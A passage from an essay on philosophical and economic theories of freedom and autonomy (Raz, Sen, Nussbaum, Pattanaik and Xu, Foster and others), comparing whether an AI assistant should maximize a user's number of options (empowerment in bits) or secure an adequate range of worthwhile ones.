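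Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that Raz was responding to a doubt he found in Ronald Dworkin and Rawls about whether liberty as such has any value. Anyone who thinks it does has to say why the freedom to practise a religion matters more than the freedom to be cruel to animals. Raz answered that a freedom matters to the extent that it contributes to an autonomous life.

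Raz thought an autonomous life has three conditions. People need certain mental abilities, including rationality, the ability to plan and some self-awareness. They need an adequate range of options. They also need independence, meaning that other people don't coerce or manipulate them. He valued these conditions only because people can use them to shape their lives, so in Taylor's terms he put exercise before opportunity.

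Independence is separate from the range of options because manipulation can leave every option in place. Raz also held that deliberate interference always invades autonomy because it subjects one person's will to another's, whereas a natural event that leaves the person with the same choices may not. He therefore has a reason, which empowerment doesn't provide, to distinguish being trapped by a jailer from being trapped by a landslide.

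### The pit and the island

Raz used two cases to show what an adequate range of options has to include. In one, a man falls into a pit that holds enough food and water to keep him alive, but he can't get out. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. In the other, a woman shares an island with a fierce animal that hunts her, and she can think of nothing but how to stay alive. Raz thought neither was autonomous.

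The man has several options if we simply count them. Three yes-or-no decisions give him eight combinations, or 3 bits of empowerment, as much as someone who can reach four rooms and four places outdoors. Ten such decisions would give him 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. But his life would go much the same whichever combination he picked, so more decisions of this kind would not make him the author of it.

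The hounded woman's survival depends on her choices. If any of eight hiding places would save her, she has 3 bits too, but all eight serve the same purpose, and she never gets to pursue another. Raz therefore required that the need to protect the life a person has must not dominate their choices. He meant more than biological survival. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the pianist lacks adequate options, even if he could live well without the piano.

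Raz also required the options to be varied. People have innate drives to move around, exercise their bodies, stimulate their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. An adequate range lets them do all of these things over a lifetime, or decline to develop any of these capacities. It includes choices with lasting consequences, such as friends and careers, and trivial ones, such as when to comb one's hair.

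Some of these options exist only because a society supports them. A person can design buildings alone, but can be an architect only where other people recognize the profession. An assistant that serves one user can help that person get into architecture school but can't create the profession.

### How much is enough

An adequate range of options is a threshold people can reach. Raz believed there are many good ways to live, that no common scale ranks them all, and that nobody could live all of them. Someone who can choose among several worthwhile careers is no less the author of their life because another isn't available.

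He thought that governments have duties to provide the conditions of autonomy, which go well beyond leaving people alone. But those duties depend on what an autonomous life requires. Once people have an adequate range, the duties give nobody a general reason to add to it, though there may be other reasons to provide a particular option, such as a new medical treatment. (Nussbaum also sets thresholds, one for each capability on her list.)

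In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall asks why anyone should settle for an adequate range of options if a better one is available. Suppose Henry has enough options but could have one more that would interest him. If we care about his autonomy, we have some reason to provide it. Wall distinguishes Henry's interest in the option from a claim to it. A claim imposes duties on other people, so Henry has one only if his interest is weighty enough to justify those duties. The duty to provide options could therefore end once Henry has enough, even if more would still benefit him.

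The explanation is less convincing for an AI assistant. If the assistant has an idle hour, adding another option may put almost no burden on other people, so a limit on their duties is a weak reason for it to stop. Better reasons would be that the extra option is worthless or would make Henry worse off.

The threshold is also vague. Wall points out that the Old Order Amish can move about, exercise their imaginations, love one another and occupy their minds, but he thinks their community surely doesn't offer an adequate range of options. Adding to the list of human drives might fix this, but people differ in what they need. If market pressures close a family farm, a man who has organized his life around it may no longer have adequate options, even if he could take another job. Raz wrote that the longer people have been committed to a project, the harder it is for them to replace it with another.

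Wall calls the options that people need in order to continue the lives they have chosen "vital options". An assistant that maximized empowerment would count trading the farm for ten new jobs as a gain. Protecting vital options would require knowing that the user was a farmer, so the assistant could not be entirely goal-agnostic. But it is much easier to find out that he farms than what he wants to do this afternoon.

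### Evil and worthless options

Raz's most disputed claim is that autonomy is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy makes a life better through the goals that a person chooses and pursues.
2. People pursue goals because they believe those goals are worthwhile. If they are mistaken, succeeding does them no good.
3. So a worthless or evil pursuit adds nothing of value to a person's life, even if the person chose it autonomously.
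4. So people lose nothing of value if worthless and evil options are unavailable.

Raz illustrates the second step with a person who counts pebbles on a beach. This person must think that counting them is good in some way, so they want to do something worthwhile, and counting pebbles isn't. If the whole argument is right, neither the freedom to be cruel to animals nor a choice among eight empty storerooms contributes anything of value to autonomy.

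But the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that a person who chooses both realizes one option and blocks the others. In a passage Wall quotes, Hurka says autonomy therefore makes a person "more widely active and practically efficacious". Someone who picks one of ten careers has also turned down nine, which a person with only one possible career can't do. On this view, additional options have value in themselves, even for someone who would have chosen the same career anyway. Even bad options, such as a bribe, can have this value, because having them allows a person to turn them down.

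Of the arguments about autonomy, Hurka's comes closest to supporting an assistant that maximizes options, because a larger option set gives a person more to reject. But his view seems to require that people actually reject some options. The woman who taps "yes" to whatever her assistant suggests never turned down the 63 other possible evenings, and another 64 would make no difference to her. Wall accepts that declining a worthless option can enhance autonomy, at least up to a point, but adds that extra worthless options don't improve the set when people already have plenty of good ones.

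Evil options raise a further difficulty because people can pursue good things in wrongful ways. Wall uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks that this was immoral, but that Gauguin still had an interest in being able to go, because painting was central to his life. That interest gave him no claim to anyone's help. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) likewise concludes that Raz's claims about bad options are too strong.

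These objections don't refute the weaker position that worthless options usually add little and that nobody has a duty to provide evil ones. That position is enough to reject any measure that weights every option equally.

Raz's theory still requires someone to decide which options are worthless. It is perfectionist, meaning that it allows governments to act on judgments about which ways of living are good. Critics object that this invites paternalism, and Raz did accept some. He thought coercion usually insults people by treating them as if they were not autonomous, but that coercion by an ideal liberal state, committed to protecting autonomy, would not. This may not reassure the person being coerced, since every paternalist government can describe itself that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some liberals think that respecting people means viewing them from the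 outside and taking their choices at face value.

The objection is stronger against blocking an option than against declining to spend time on it. An assistant with one free hour cannot work on every option, and maximizing empowerment still involves a judgment about their value, namely that all of them are equally worth an hour's work.

### When another option is a burden

Rawls thought it rational for people choosing principles of justice behind the "veil of ignorance" to want more liberty, because nobody has to use it and no one can "suffer from greater liberty". Gerald Dworkin argued against this kind of reasoning in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). He set aside easy cases, such as a gambler who must pick the winner from a larger field of horses, and asked whether more choice could harm someone when everything else is equal.

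He gave several reasons why it could. Making decisions takes time and effort and can cause worry. A person who can change an outcome also becomes responsible for it, even if they leave things as they are. And once an option exists, other people may pressure the person to take it.

Annegarn (2014), in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, applies these arguments to an imagined future in which parents can safely have an embryo genetically altered to make the child taller or more intelligent. Parents are free to refuse, but they can no longer have a child without justifying its genes to anyone. They must decide whether refusing is right, perhaps explain it to the child later, and resist neighbours who think every child should have the advantage.

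Dworkin showed that an extra option can leave a person worse off, but not that it usually does. He also valued choice as part of having a life of one's own, writing that "what makes a life ours is that it is shaped by our choices". In 2010, Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect of almost zero, with more options helping people in some experiments and hurting them in others.

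An extra option can never lower empowerment, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment has no reason to hesitate before giving parents this choice. It could offer to decide for them, but they would then have to answer for accepting the offer.

Other options harm the people who take them. Wall calls an option "enticing" if people tend to take it once it is available. His extreme example is the song of the Sirens, which sailors in Greek myth could not resist. People can know in advance that an enticing option will lead them away from plans they care about. But new options also help people discover that their plans were too narrow, so an assistant that removed every temptation would keep them from changing their minds when they had good reason to.

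### Two assistants and a television

Suppose a retired man can't leave home without help and spends every afternoon watching one of four television channels, so he has four options, or 2 bits. One assistant maximizes his empowerment. Another tries to secure him an adequate range of options. For simplicity, suppose that means at least one worthwhile activity that exercises his body, one that engages his imagination and one that engages his affections.

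Each assistant has time either to install 60 more channels or to arrange a lift that will take him to a choir, a vegetable garden or his sister's house. The first two rows of the table compare these possibilities. The other rows assume he already has the lift, and so has seven options, or 2.81 bits.

| Possible action | Options afterward | Empowerment afterward | Maximizing assistant | Threshold assistant |
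|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install 60 channels instead of arranging the lift | 64 | 6 bits | chooses this | rejects this |
| Arrange the lift instead of installing channels | 7 | 2.81 bits | rejects this | chooses this |
| Install 60 channels as well | 67 | 6.07 bits | does it | has no general reason to |
| Make it possible for him to read a neighbour's letters | 8 | 3 bits | does it | doesn't |
| Remove the television at his request | 3 | 1.58 bits | refuses | does it |

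If the lift were the only option, both assistants would arrange it. They disagree when many similar options compete with a few different ones. The maximizing assistant chooses the channels because 60 options outnumber three, although the man would still spend every afternoon in front of the television. Economists later tried to include variety in formal measures of freedom, which might correct this mistake. But a measure of variety alone would still count reading the neighbour's letters as a gain.

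In the last row, the man asks the assistant to remove an enticing option. He has found that he watches television all afternoon when he meant to go out, so he wants the television taken away, like the smoker who gives up the car keys. The threshold assistant can agree because the choir, the garden and his sister's house still give him an adequate range. If television were his only option, the assistant would find the request harder to grant, since he would end up much like the man in the pit.

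The threshold assistant's weakness is that its designers have to judge what is worthwhile and how much is enough. Some of the 60 channels might show operas or astronomy lectures, and a man who loved either could reasonably prefer them to the choir. If he asks for them, the threshold assistant can install them because he wants them. But if he has never heard an opera, he may not know to ask, and the maximizing assistant would have given him the chance to discover it.

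## From 1990: attempts to measure freedom by counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice each one offers, regardless of how much a person would benefit from using it. They showed that three assumptions that seem plausible lead to ranking the sets by the number of options in each. Few people would defend that as a way to measure freedom, since an assistant that used it would install 60 television channels rather than arrange a lift to a choir.

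Suppose a commuter can get to work in one or more of seven ways: on foot, by bike, by bus, by train, or in a red, blue or green car. Pattanaik and Xu's assumptions, or axioms, amount to this:

1. Single options are equal. Someone who can only take the train has as much freedom of choice as someone who can only walk, because neither has any.
2. A second option helps. Being able to walk or take the train offers more freedom than being able to do only one of them.
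3. Common additions cancel out. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.

One commuter can walk or take the train, and another can drive a red car or a blue car. Single options offer equal freedom, so the train alone offers as much as the red car alone. Adding walking to both keeps them equal, so a choice between the train and walking offers as much freedom as a choice between the red car and walking. Walking alone also offers as much freedom as the blue car alone. Adding the red car to both shows that a choice between the red car and walking offers as much freedom as a choice between the red car and the blue car. By transitivity, the two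 commuters have equal freedom. The same reasoning applies to any two sets of two options.

A red and a blue car offer more freedom than a red car alone. Adding a green car to both sets preserves that ranking, so all three cars offer more freedom than the red and green cars. Choosing between the red and green cars offers the same freedom as choosing between walking and the train, because each choice has two options. Someone who can choose among three colours of car is therefore freer than someone who can walk or take the train.

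The same reasoning applies to larger sets. Walking-or-cycling equals red-or-blue, so adding the train to both shows that walking, cycling and the train together equal the red car, the blue car and the train. Red-or-train equals red-or-green, so adding the blue car to both shows that the red car, the blue car and the train equal the three cars. Walking, cycling and the train together therefore equal the three cars. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of the same size are equal and that a larger set always ranks above a smaller one. This is the cardinality rule, which ranks option sets by the number of options in them.

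### Which assumption is to blame

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) report in their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* that many people, including Pattanaik and Xu, find it too naive. Anyone who doubts that a choice among three colours of car gives a person more freedom than a choice between a train and a pair of shoes has to reject at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

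Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested which assumption leads to ranking sets by their number of options by weakening the assumptions one at a time. If a second option need not increase freedom but never reduces it, only one other ranking becomes possible, in which every set offers the same freedom. Foster then also dropped the part of the third assumption about removing options, which allows rules that count options up to some number and ignore any beyond it. If that number is three, a commuter with three cars is as free as one with all seven ways of travelling.

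None of these rules depends on what the options are, and Foster concluded that the key assumption is that single options are equal. A rule that stops counting at three resembles Raz's adequate range, because extra options stop mattering past a certain point, but three television channels would satisfy the rule as well as three careers would.

### The same count in bits

When actions are reliable, empowerment satisfies all three assumptions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that k distinguishable outcomes then give log₂ k bits. One outcome therefore gives 0 bits, whatever it is, and two give 1. Adding the same new outcome to two sets raises k by one in each, so the larger set still scores higher. Because log₂ k always rises with k, empowerment ranks situations exactly as counting does. The commuter with three cars has 1.58 bits, and the one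 who can walk or take the train has 1.

The logarithm affects which risks an assistant takes. Suppose it can either give the commuter four ways to travel for certain or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave her with eight ways or one. The gamble gives her more options on average (4.5 rather than 4) but less empowerment on average (1.5 bits rather than 2). An assistant that maximized average empowerment would refuse the gamble, while one that maximized the average number of options would take it.

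Pattanaik and Xu's theorem assumes that people get whatever they choose. Suppose instead that the railway sends a bus on half the days when the commuter buys a train ticket. Suppose also that the assistant's model records how she travelled. If she can buy a ticket or walk, an observer who sees how she travelled always knows which she chose, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If she can buy a ticket or take the ordinary bus, an observer who sees her on a bus cannot tell which she chose, so her empowerment is only log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits.

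So adding the same option to two equally ranked sets can make them unequal. Walking alone and the bus alone both give 0 bits, but adding the same train ticket to each makes them unequal. With noise, empowerment therefore makes finer distinctions than a count, because options with overlapping results add less. Noise doesn't help with the cars, though, because choosing a red car never results in a blue one, so their results don't overlap.

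### Where one option ends and another begins

Counting options requires deciding what counts as one option. Empowerment partly settles this by counting results instead of actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent whose 100 actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If 99 of them had one effect and the last had another, its empowerment would be 1 bit, the same as if it had only two actions with different effects.

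But someone still has to decide which results count as different. The commuter ends up at the same desk however she travels, so whether her trips have different results depends on what the assistant's designer records about her morning.

| What the designer records | Train or walking | Red, blue or green car |
|---|---|---|
| where she is at nine o'clock | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| her kind of transport | 1 bit | 0 bits |
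| her kind of transport and its colour | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

The two sets first tie, then the train and walking rank higher, and then the cars do, although the commuter's life has not changed. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) acknowledge in *Empowerment* that choices about how to apply the measure can affect the result.

The problem looks worse when outcomes vary continuously, because a driver who can park anywhere along a road has infinitely many places to stop. *C-STEP* (2026) deals with this by adding a small random error to each outcome, so that places very close together become hard to tell apart. Changing the size of the error shifts every situation's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which situation scores highest. Dividing a road into equal stretches has a similar effect. If one driver can use 16 kilometres of road and another can use 4, one-kilometre stretches give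 them 4 bits and 2 bits. Half-kilometre stretches give them 5 and 3, still a gap of 2 bits.

That answer works if the designer can divide everything equally finely. Two stretches of road can be compared this way, but stretches of road and shades of paint have no common unit. A designer who records locations to the nearest kilometre and colours to the nearest shade has given colour more weight, perhaps without meaning to.

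### Three wonderful options and three dismal ones

Sen objected to the claim that a person with only one option has the same freedom whatever that option is. As Barberà and colleagues recount, he imagined wanting to walk home from the office. He thought it absurd to say that he would have as much effective freedom if he could only hop home on one leg as if he could only walk normally. The same reasoning casts doubt on the assumption that a second option adds freedom, because being allowed to hop adds little for someone who can already walk.

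Foster gives a larger example based on Sen's work, in which one set contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option and another contains a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. For the commuter, the good set might be walking, cycling and the train, and the bad set might be hopping, crawling and walking backwards. Each set has three options and an empowerment of 1.58 bits, so both measures rank the sets as equal.

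The simplest way to account for quality is to judge a set by its best option, but Sen had rejected that with his example of fasting and starving. So economists tried combining the quality of options with their number. Suppose the commuter prefers the train to the bike and the bike to walking. A rule that compares best options first, and uses numbers only to break ties, ranks having only the train above having the choice of cycling or walking. A rule that compares numbers first ranks the choice of cycling or walking higher. A weighted sum would allow trade-offs between quality and number, but someone would have to choose the weights.

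In 1991 Sen suggested a different test, under which one set offers at least as much freedom as a second if each option in the second can be matched with its own option in the first that is at least as good. The three good ways of travelling pass this test against the three dismal ones. The train alone and cycling-or-walking remain unranked, because the train can't be matched with two options at once. Foster estimates that with five options in strict order of preference, the test leaves about 15% of comparisons between sets undecided.

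Awkwardly for Sen, this test implies that being able to walk or hop offers more freedom than only being able to walk, because nothing in the smaller set matches hopping. He later proposed a stricter condition, under which a set offers more freedom than another only if its best option is also better. Hopping then adds no freedom, but a commuter who prefers the train also gains no freedom from getting a bike.

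In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, the French economist Nicolas Gravel identified a more general difficulty. Suppose one set offers more freedom than another only if it contains all the other's options and at least one more, and every other comparison depends on which set's best option the person prefers. Suppose also that the commuter likes the bus and the bike equally, and prefers both to walking. Cycling-or-walking ranks above cycling alone because it contains an extra option. But the bus alone ties with both of those sets, because its best option is as good as theirs, even though one of them ranks above the other.

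Gravel proved that a ranking of this sort is transitive only if the person already prefers having more freedom. Freedom then matters in the ranking only because the person prefers it, not for its own sake. Barberà and colleagues think such impossibility results are less serious than they look, because the results depend on assuming that one set offers more freedom than another only if it contains all of the other's options. If the number of options measured freedom instead, cycling-or-walking would rank strictly above the bus and the inconsistency would disappear. But this would bring back the counting that Sen meant preferences to correct.

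### Two cars and a train

People who accept that all single options offer equal freedom can still reject the result about cars. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, point out that being forced to drive a blue car might be no better or worse for freedom than being forced to take the train. But if both travellers also get a red car, the first can choose only the colour of the car, while the second can choose between a car and a train. This is an objection to the assumption that adding the same option to two sets doesn't change how their freedom compares.

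In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a remedy: sort options into groups of similar ones and count the groups. The three cars then count as one option, and walking and the train count as two. The weakness of this rule is that it allows no degrees of similarity. A designer would have to decide whether a bike is similar to a car, and the decision could change the ranking.

Bervoets and Gravel's own rule needs only an ordering of pairs from most to least different. Their example has four ways of travelling between two cities, and the order they suggest is:

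1. walking and the train
2. walking and the car
3. the bike and the train
4. the bike and the car
5. the car and the train
6. the bike and walking

The rule ranks each set by its most different pair. Walking and the train therefore offer more diversity than the bike, car and train together, which Bervoets and Gravel find reasonable. But this pair also offers as much diversity as all four modes of transport, which they concede is counterintuitive. One solution would be to break ties by comparing the next most different pairs.

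Even with that correction, being different doesn't make an option worth having. If hopping differs more from taking the train than walking does, a commuter who can hop or take the train has more diverse options than one who can walk or take the train.

Measures based on entropy, which biologists use for the diversity of species, depend only on how common each species is, not on how much the species differ. Bervoets and Gravel object that a world divided equally between two species of fly scores the same as one divided equally between chimpanzees and seahorses. Effective empowerment has the same limitation. When actions are reliable, it equals the entropy of what the person does, so a commuter who alternates between a red and a blue car scores 1 bit, the same as one who alternates between walking and the train.

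### What a reasonable person might prefer

In 1982, Jones and Sugden suggested measuring a person's freedom using the preferences that reasonable people might have in that person's position, not only the person's own. As Barberà and colleagues explain, they called an option "significant" in a set if some reasonable person would prefer it to every other option in the set. For a commuter who can otherwise only walk, a bus is significant because some reasonable people would rather ride. Hopping to work is insignificant because no reasonable person would prefer it to walking. It seems natural that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one makes no difference.

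These two principles conflict with the rule that all single options offer equal freedom. Every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, so adding walking to hopping increases freedom, but adding hopping to walking makes no difference. Having both options therefore offers more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone, which is impossible if hopping alone and walking alone offer equal freedom.

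Which principle to give up depends on why choice matters. If it matters because it gives people access to good things, situations with only one option aren't all equal. But John Stuart Mill thought that choosing also develops a person's faculties, and Sugden argued that on this view adding a significant option can make things worse. The commuter may have to think carefully about whether to cycle, take the bus or take the train. If her employer then offers a free car with a driver, the choice may become obvious, giving her less reason to exercise her judgment even if she is better off.

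A designer might try counting only the options that some reasonable person would choose. Puppe and Xu examine a version of this rule in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. They call an option essential if removing it from a set would reduce freedom, for example because it is the best in the set under some relevant preference. To compare two sets, they pool the options and see which set contains more of the essential ones. If every option is always essential, this is the cardinality rule.

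Their rule can produce circular rankings. Suppose each of three slow buses is some reasonable person's favourite, but nobody would take any of them if an express train ran. Suppose also that some people would still rather walk or cycle than take the express.

- The three buses beat walking-or-cycling, by three essential options to two.
- Walking-or-cycling beats the express, by two to one.
- The express beats the three buses, by one to none, because it makes all of them inessential.

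An assistant that followed this rule could replace the buses with the express, then the express with walking and cycling, then walking and cycling with the buses, and count every change as an improvement.

Foster's "effective freedom" avoids such circles by comparing the best option in each set. One set has at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference the person might have. Suppose that on some mornings the commuter is in a hurry and prefers the train, then the car, then the bike, then walking. On other mornings she wants exercise and her preferences are reversed. Walking and the train then give her more effective freedom than the bike and the car, although each set has two options, because they include her favourite on both kinds of morning.

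This also helps with the cars. A second colour can add something only if the commuter might care about colour in some mood. Whether two outcomes are different options depends on her possible preferences, not on what the designer chose to record. But the ranking often has gaps. It can't compare having only the option to walk with having only the train, since each is better on some mornings.

To fill the gaps, Foster suggests counting every option that a set can match or beat whatever the person's preference is. Walking and the train together match or beat all four ways of travelling, so they score 4. The bike and the car match or beat only themselves, so they score 2. If the commuter had just one possible preference, this rule would judge each set by its best option. If we knew nothing about what she might want, and so had to allow for any conceivable preference, including one for hopping,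 it would become the cardinality rule.

### Not knowing what one will want

Sometimes we do know very little, and that is the best case for counting. Salge and colleagues observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. The economist David Kreps gave this preference for flexibility a mathematical form in 1979. Suppose a person picks an option set today and an option from it tomorrow, without yet knowing what they will want tomorrow. The value of a set A is then

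V(A) = Σ p(s) × max over x in A of u(x, s)

Here s is a possible state of the person's tastes, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how much they would value option x in that state. The formula takes the value of the best option in the set for each state and averages these values, weighted by probability.

Kreps proved that a ranking of option sets fits this formula if it meets two conditions. First, a set must never rank below a smaller set that it contains. Second, if adding certain options to a set makes no difference, adding them must still make no difference once the set has grown. So a person who likes to keep options open behaves as if uncertain about future tastes. But many combinations of tastes and probabilities can fit the same ranking, so the theorem doesn't show which tastes the person expects.

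The commuter has a reason to want options because she is uncertain, but that doesn't mean she has a reason to count them. Suppose hurried and unhurried mornings are equally likely, and she values each way of travelling as follows.

| | Hurried morning | Morning for exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 8 | 2 |
| Bike | 6 | 8 |
| Walking | 0 | 10 |

The train and the car together are worth 6 to her, the average of 10 and 2. The bike alone is worth 7, so she is better off with that one option than with those two. Walking and the train together are worth 10, and adding the bike and the car would gain her nothing.

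Someone who knows exactly what they want can also have a reason to keep options open. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that might run out of a dish on the menu. In such cases the number of options does matter. If each of the commuter's ways of travelling fails one day in ten, independently of the others, she can get to work on 90% of days with one option, 99% with two and 99.9% with three. But a red car and a blue car would get stuck in the same traffic jam, so a car and a train make a better pair.

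In 1995, Kenneth Arrow used a formula like Kreps's to measure freedom. Foster shows that it ranks sets of options the same way as counting does if every possible order of preference is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it matches or beats. With four ways of travelling, there are 24 possible orders, and each option is worth from 1 to 4. On average, a single option is worth 2.5, two are worth 3.33, three are worth 3.75 and all four are worth 4. Each added option increases the value, but by less than the one before, as with bits.

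Treating all preferences as equally likely isn't a neutral way to handle ignorance, because the result depends on how the designer divides up the options. If the commuter can walk, take the train or drive one of three cars that differ only in colour, and the designer counts each car separately, there is a 60% chance that her favourite is a car. If the designer ignores colour, the chance falls to 33%, even though having more colours to choose from doesn't make people more likely to want to drive.

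Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, found a similar limit from an engineering perspective. They asked how much an agent can gain by changing its behaviour once it learns what its reward is. In worlds with a finite number of states, they proved that higher empowerment guarantees a larger minimum gain, provided that the unknown reward isn't more likely to favour some states than others. This partially supports the hypothesis of Salge and colleagues that empowerment is useful for a wide range of goals. But if some rewards are more likely than others, a highly empowered situation may offer no gain at all. In continuous worlds, empowerment can be arbitrarily high while the gain is arbitrarily small. A garage with 64 colours of car gives the commuter 6 bits, but will hardly help her adapt if she might want exercise tomorrow.

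### Carter's case for freedom as such

Ian Carter, who would answer Taylor's example of traffic lights by counting combinations of actions, has argued that freedom has "non-specific" value. He means that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do. People can likewise sensibly want more money without having anything in mind to buy. Part of Carter's case is that nobody can foresee which options will turn out to matter, so people have a reason to want more freedom in general.

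If Carter is right, it makes sense to ask how free someone is overall, a question Ronald Dworkin thought unimportant. Carter's view also suggests a reply to Sen about hopping. Barberà and colleagues distinguish how much freedom a set of options offers from how much that freedom is worth, a distinction they find in the work of Carter and the Dutch philosopher Martin van Hees. On this view, permission to hop makes the commuter slightly freer, but the extra freedom is worth little or nothing to her. Counting options could then fairly measure how much freedom she has, even though it is a poor measure of how well off she is.

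The reply works better for describing the commuter's freedom than for deciding how an assistant should increase it. Carter doesn't deny that particular options also have their own value, and an assistant with one free hour has to weigh that value against the value of having more options in general. The argument from ignorance also supports some additions more than others. We can't rule out that the commuter will one day be glad of a fourth colour of car, but she is much more likely to learn something about how she wants to live from a bike.

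## From 2000: a fixed list of central capabilities or open-ended expansion

Carter's argument gives an assistant with a free hour a reason to add options but no help in choosing which ones. Martha Nussbaum helps with that choice by listing ten things that everyone should be able to do or be. She defended the list in *Women and Human Development* and has revised it over the years. The version below comes from her *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003).

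| Central capability | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Life | living to a normal age |
| Bodily health | good health, enough food, shelter |
| Bodily integrity | moving about freely, safety from assault (also at home), choice about sex and having children |
| Senses, imagination and thought | thinking and creating, with an adequate education and freedom of speech and worship |
| Emotions | loving, grieving and being angry with good reason, without being stunted by fear |
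| Practical reason | forming a view of what is good and planning one's own life |
| Affiliation | living with others, and having their respect as an equal |
| Other species | living in relation to animals, plants and nature |
| Play | laughing and enjoying recreation |
| Control over one's environment | taking part in politics, and owning property and seeking work on equal terms |

Nussbaum holds that a society, however rich, is not fully just unless it guarantees every citizen an adequate threshold level of each of the ten capabilities. More of one capability can't make up for too little of another, although a government may have to set priorities for a while. A high average isn't enough either, because *Creating Capabilities* (2011) takes "each person as an end". Raz, by contrast, wanted the range of options to be adequate as a whole.

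The thresholds apply to what people can do, not to what they do. The Amish think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can support a right to vote that they will never use. Nussbaum also keeps the items general so that countries can spell them out differently. A free-speech law that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States.

The case of the retired man with four television channels is easy to decide using the list. A lift to his sister's house helps with affiliation and moving about, while 60 more channels probably don't bring him closer to any threshold.

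### Freedoms that conflict, and freedoms that are bad

Nussbaum argues for having a list because "more freedom" may not be a coherent goal. If rich people are free to make large campaign donations, other people's votes count for less. If factories are free to pollute, citizens are not free to enjoy clean air. More generally, one person is free to do something only if others are not free to stop them. So anyone who promotes freedom has to decide which freedoms to protect.

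Freedoms also differ in worth. Nussbaum thinks that the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is trivial, and that a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty is bad. The amount people would pay for a freedom is a poor measure of its worth. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but of the two she regards only the vote as a basic entitlement.

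Sen answered Nussbaum at a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001. He said that freedom is always good in itself, though people can misuse it, just as male strength is a good thing that some men use to beat women. Nussbaum replied that some freedoms are inherently unjust, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

Carter could agree with Sen here and say that even this freedom has a little value, but that the harm to other people outweighs it. Nussbaum's argument doesn't depend on rejecting this, because a government has to rank conflicting freedoms even if all of them have some value. An assistant with limited time also has to rank them, and one that maximizes empowerment has already done so by giving every distinguishable outcome equal weight.

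### Sen's objection to a final list

Sen accepted lists in general. He had used several himself and helped design the United Nations' Human Development Index, which relies on a very short one. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004) and *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005), he objected to a list that theorists fix in advance, permanently and for every purpose. He pointed out that leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero in every decision based on the list.

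One of his reasons was that circumstances change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. By 2005, he thought internet access had become an important capability for all Indians. People also learn from argument. Feminist economists drew attention to freedoms that others had barely noticed, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

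A list of capabilities doesn't supply their relative weights. Sen rejected any strict order in which, say, the smallest gain in nutrition always outranks the largest gain in shelter. Food should come first when people have homes but are starving, but shelter may matter more when they are well fed and sleeping in the cold.

Nussbaum calls her list open to revision, so she and Sen are closer than their quarrel suggests. They differ over what justifies an item. Nussbaum thinks a good philosophical argument can show that every country, including the United States, should guarantee health care, even if its citizens don't yet agree. Sen thinks a claim has to survive open public discussion. He too could tell a country that it was wrong, because he wanted that discussion to cross borders rather than be settled by a vote in one country. He also denied that a repressive government could refute a human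 right by preventing people from talking about it.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing the capability approach in general with particular theories and applications of it. In *Critiques and Debates* (Robeyns, 2017), she argues that the general approach can't have a single list because people use it for so many purposes, but that each theory or application needs its own. A study of poverty and a theory of justice, for example, would select different capabilities. In *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (Robeyns, 2003), she had proposed criteria for selecting capabilities and used them to draw up a list for studying gender inequality in Western societies. Women came out worse than men on some of its dimensions and better on a few. By the same reasoning, the designer of a fall alarm and the designer of a reading tutor shouldn't expect to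 share a list.

### A floor, and a person's own plans

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turned these ideas into a formal model of when an AI system helps someone. The model combines a minimum that applies whatever the person wants with an assessment based entirely on what they want.

They begin with Sen's capability set, which they write as

Q = { b : b = f(x; s, c) for some f in F and some x in X }

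As before, b is a list of functionings, x is a bundle of resources, and f is a way of using them. The variable c stands for the person's own characteristics, which Sen's account also includes. London and Heidari add s for the society the person lives in, including its infrastructure and norms. For example, knowing how to read is part of c, while a bus route to the library is part of s.

A second set contains only the lives that meet Nussbaum's thresholds:

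Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ }

Here r is a life's rating on each central capability, and θ is the minimum for each. The minimum can vary with c, since some severe disabilities put certain levels out of reach, but it can't vary with the person's wealth or society. London and Heidari call Q* a person's "real freedom".

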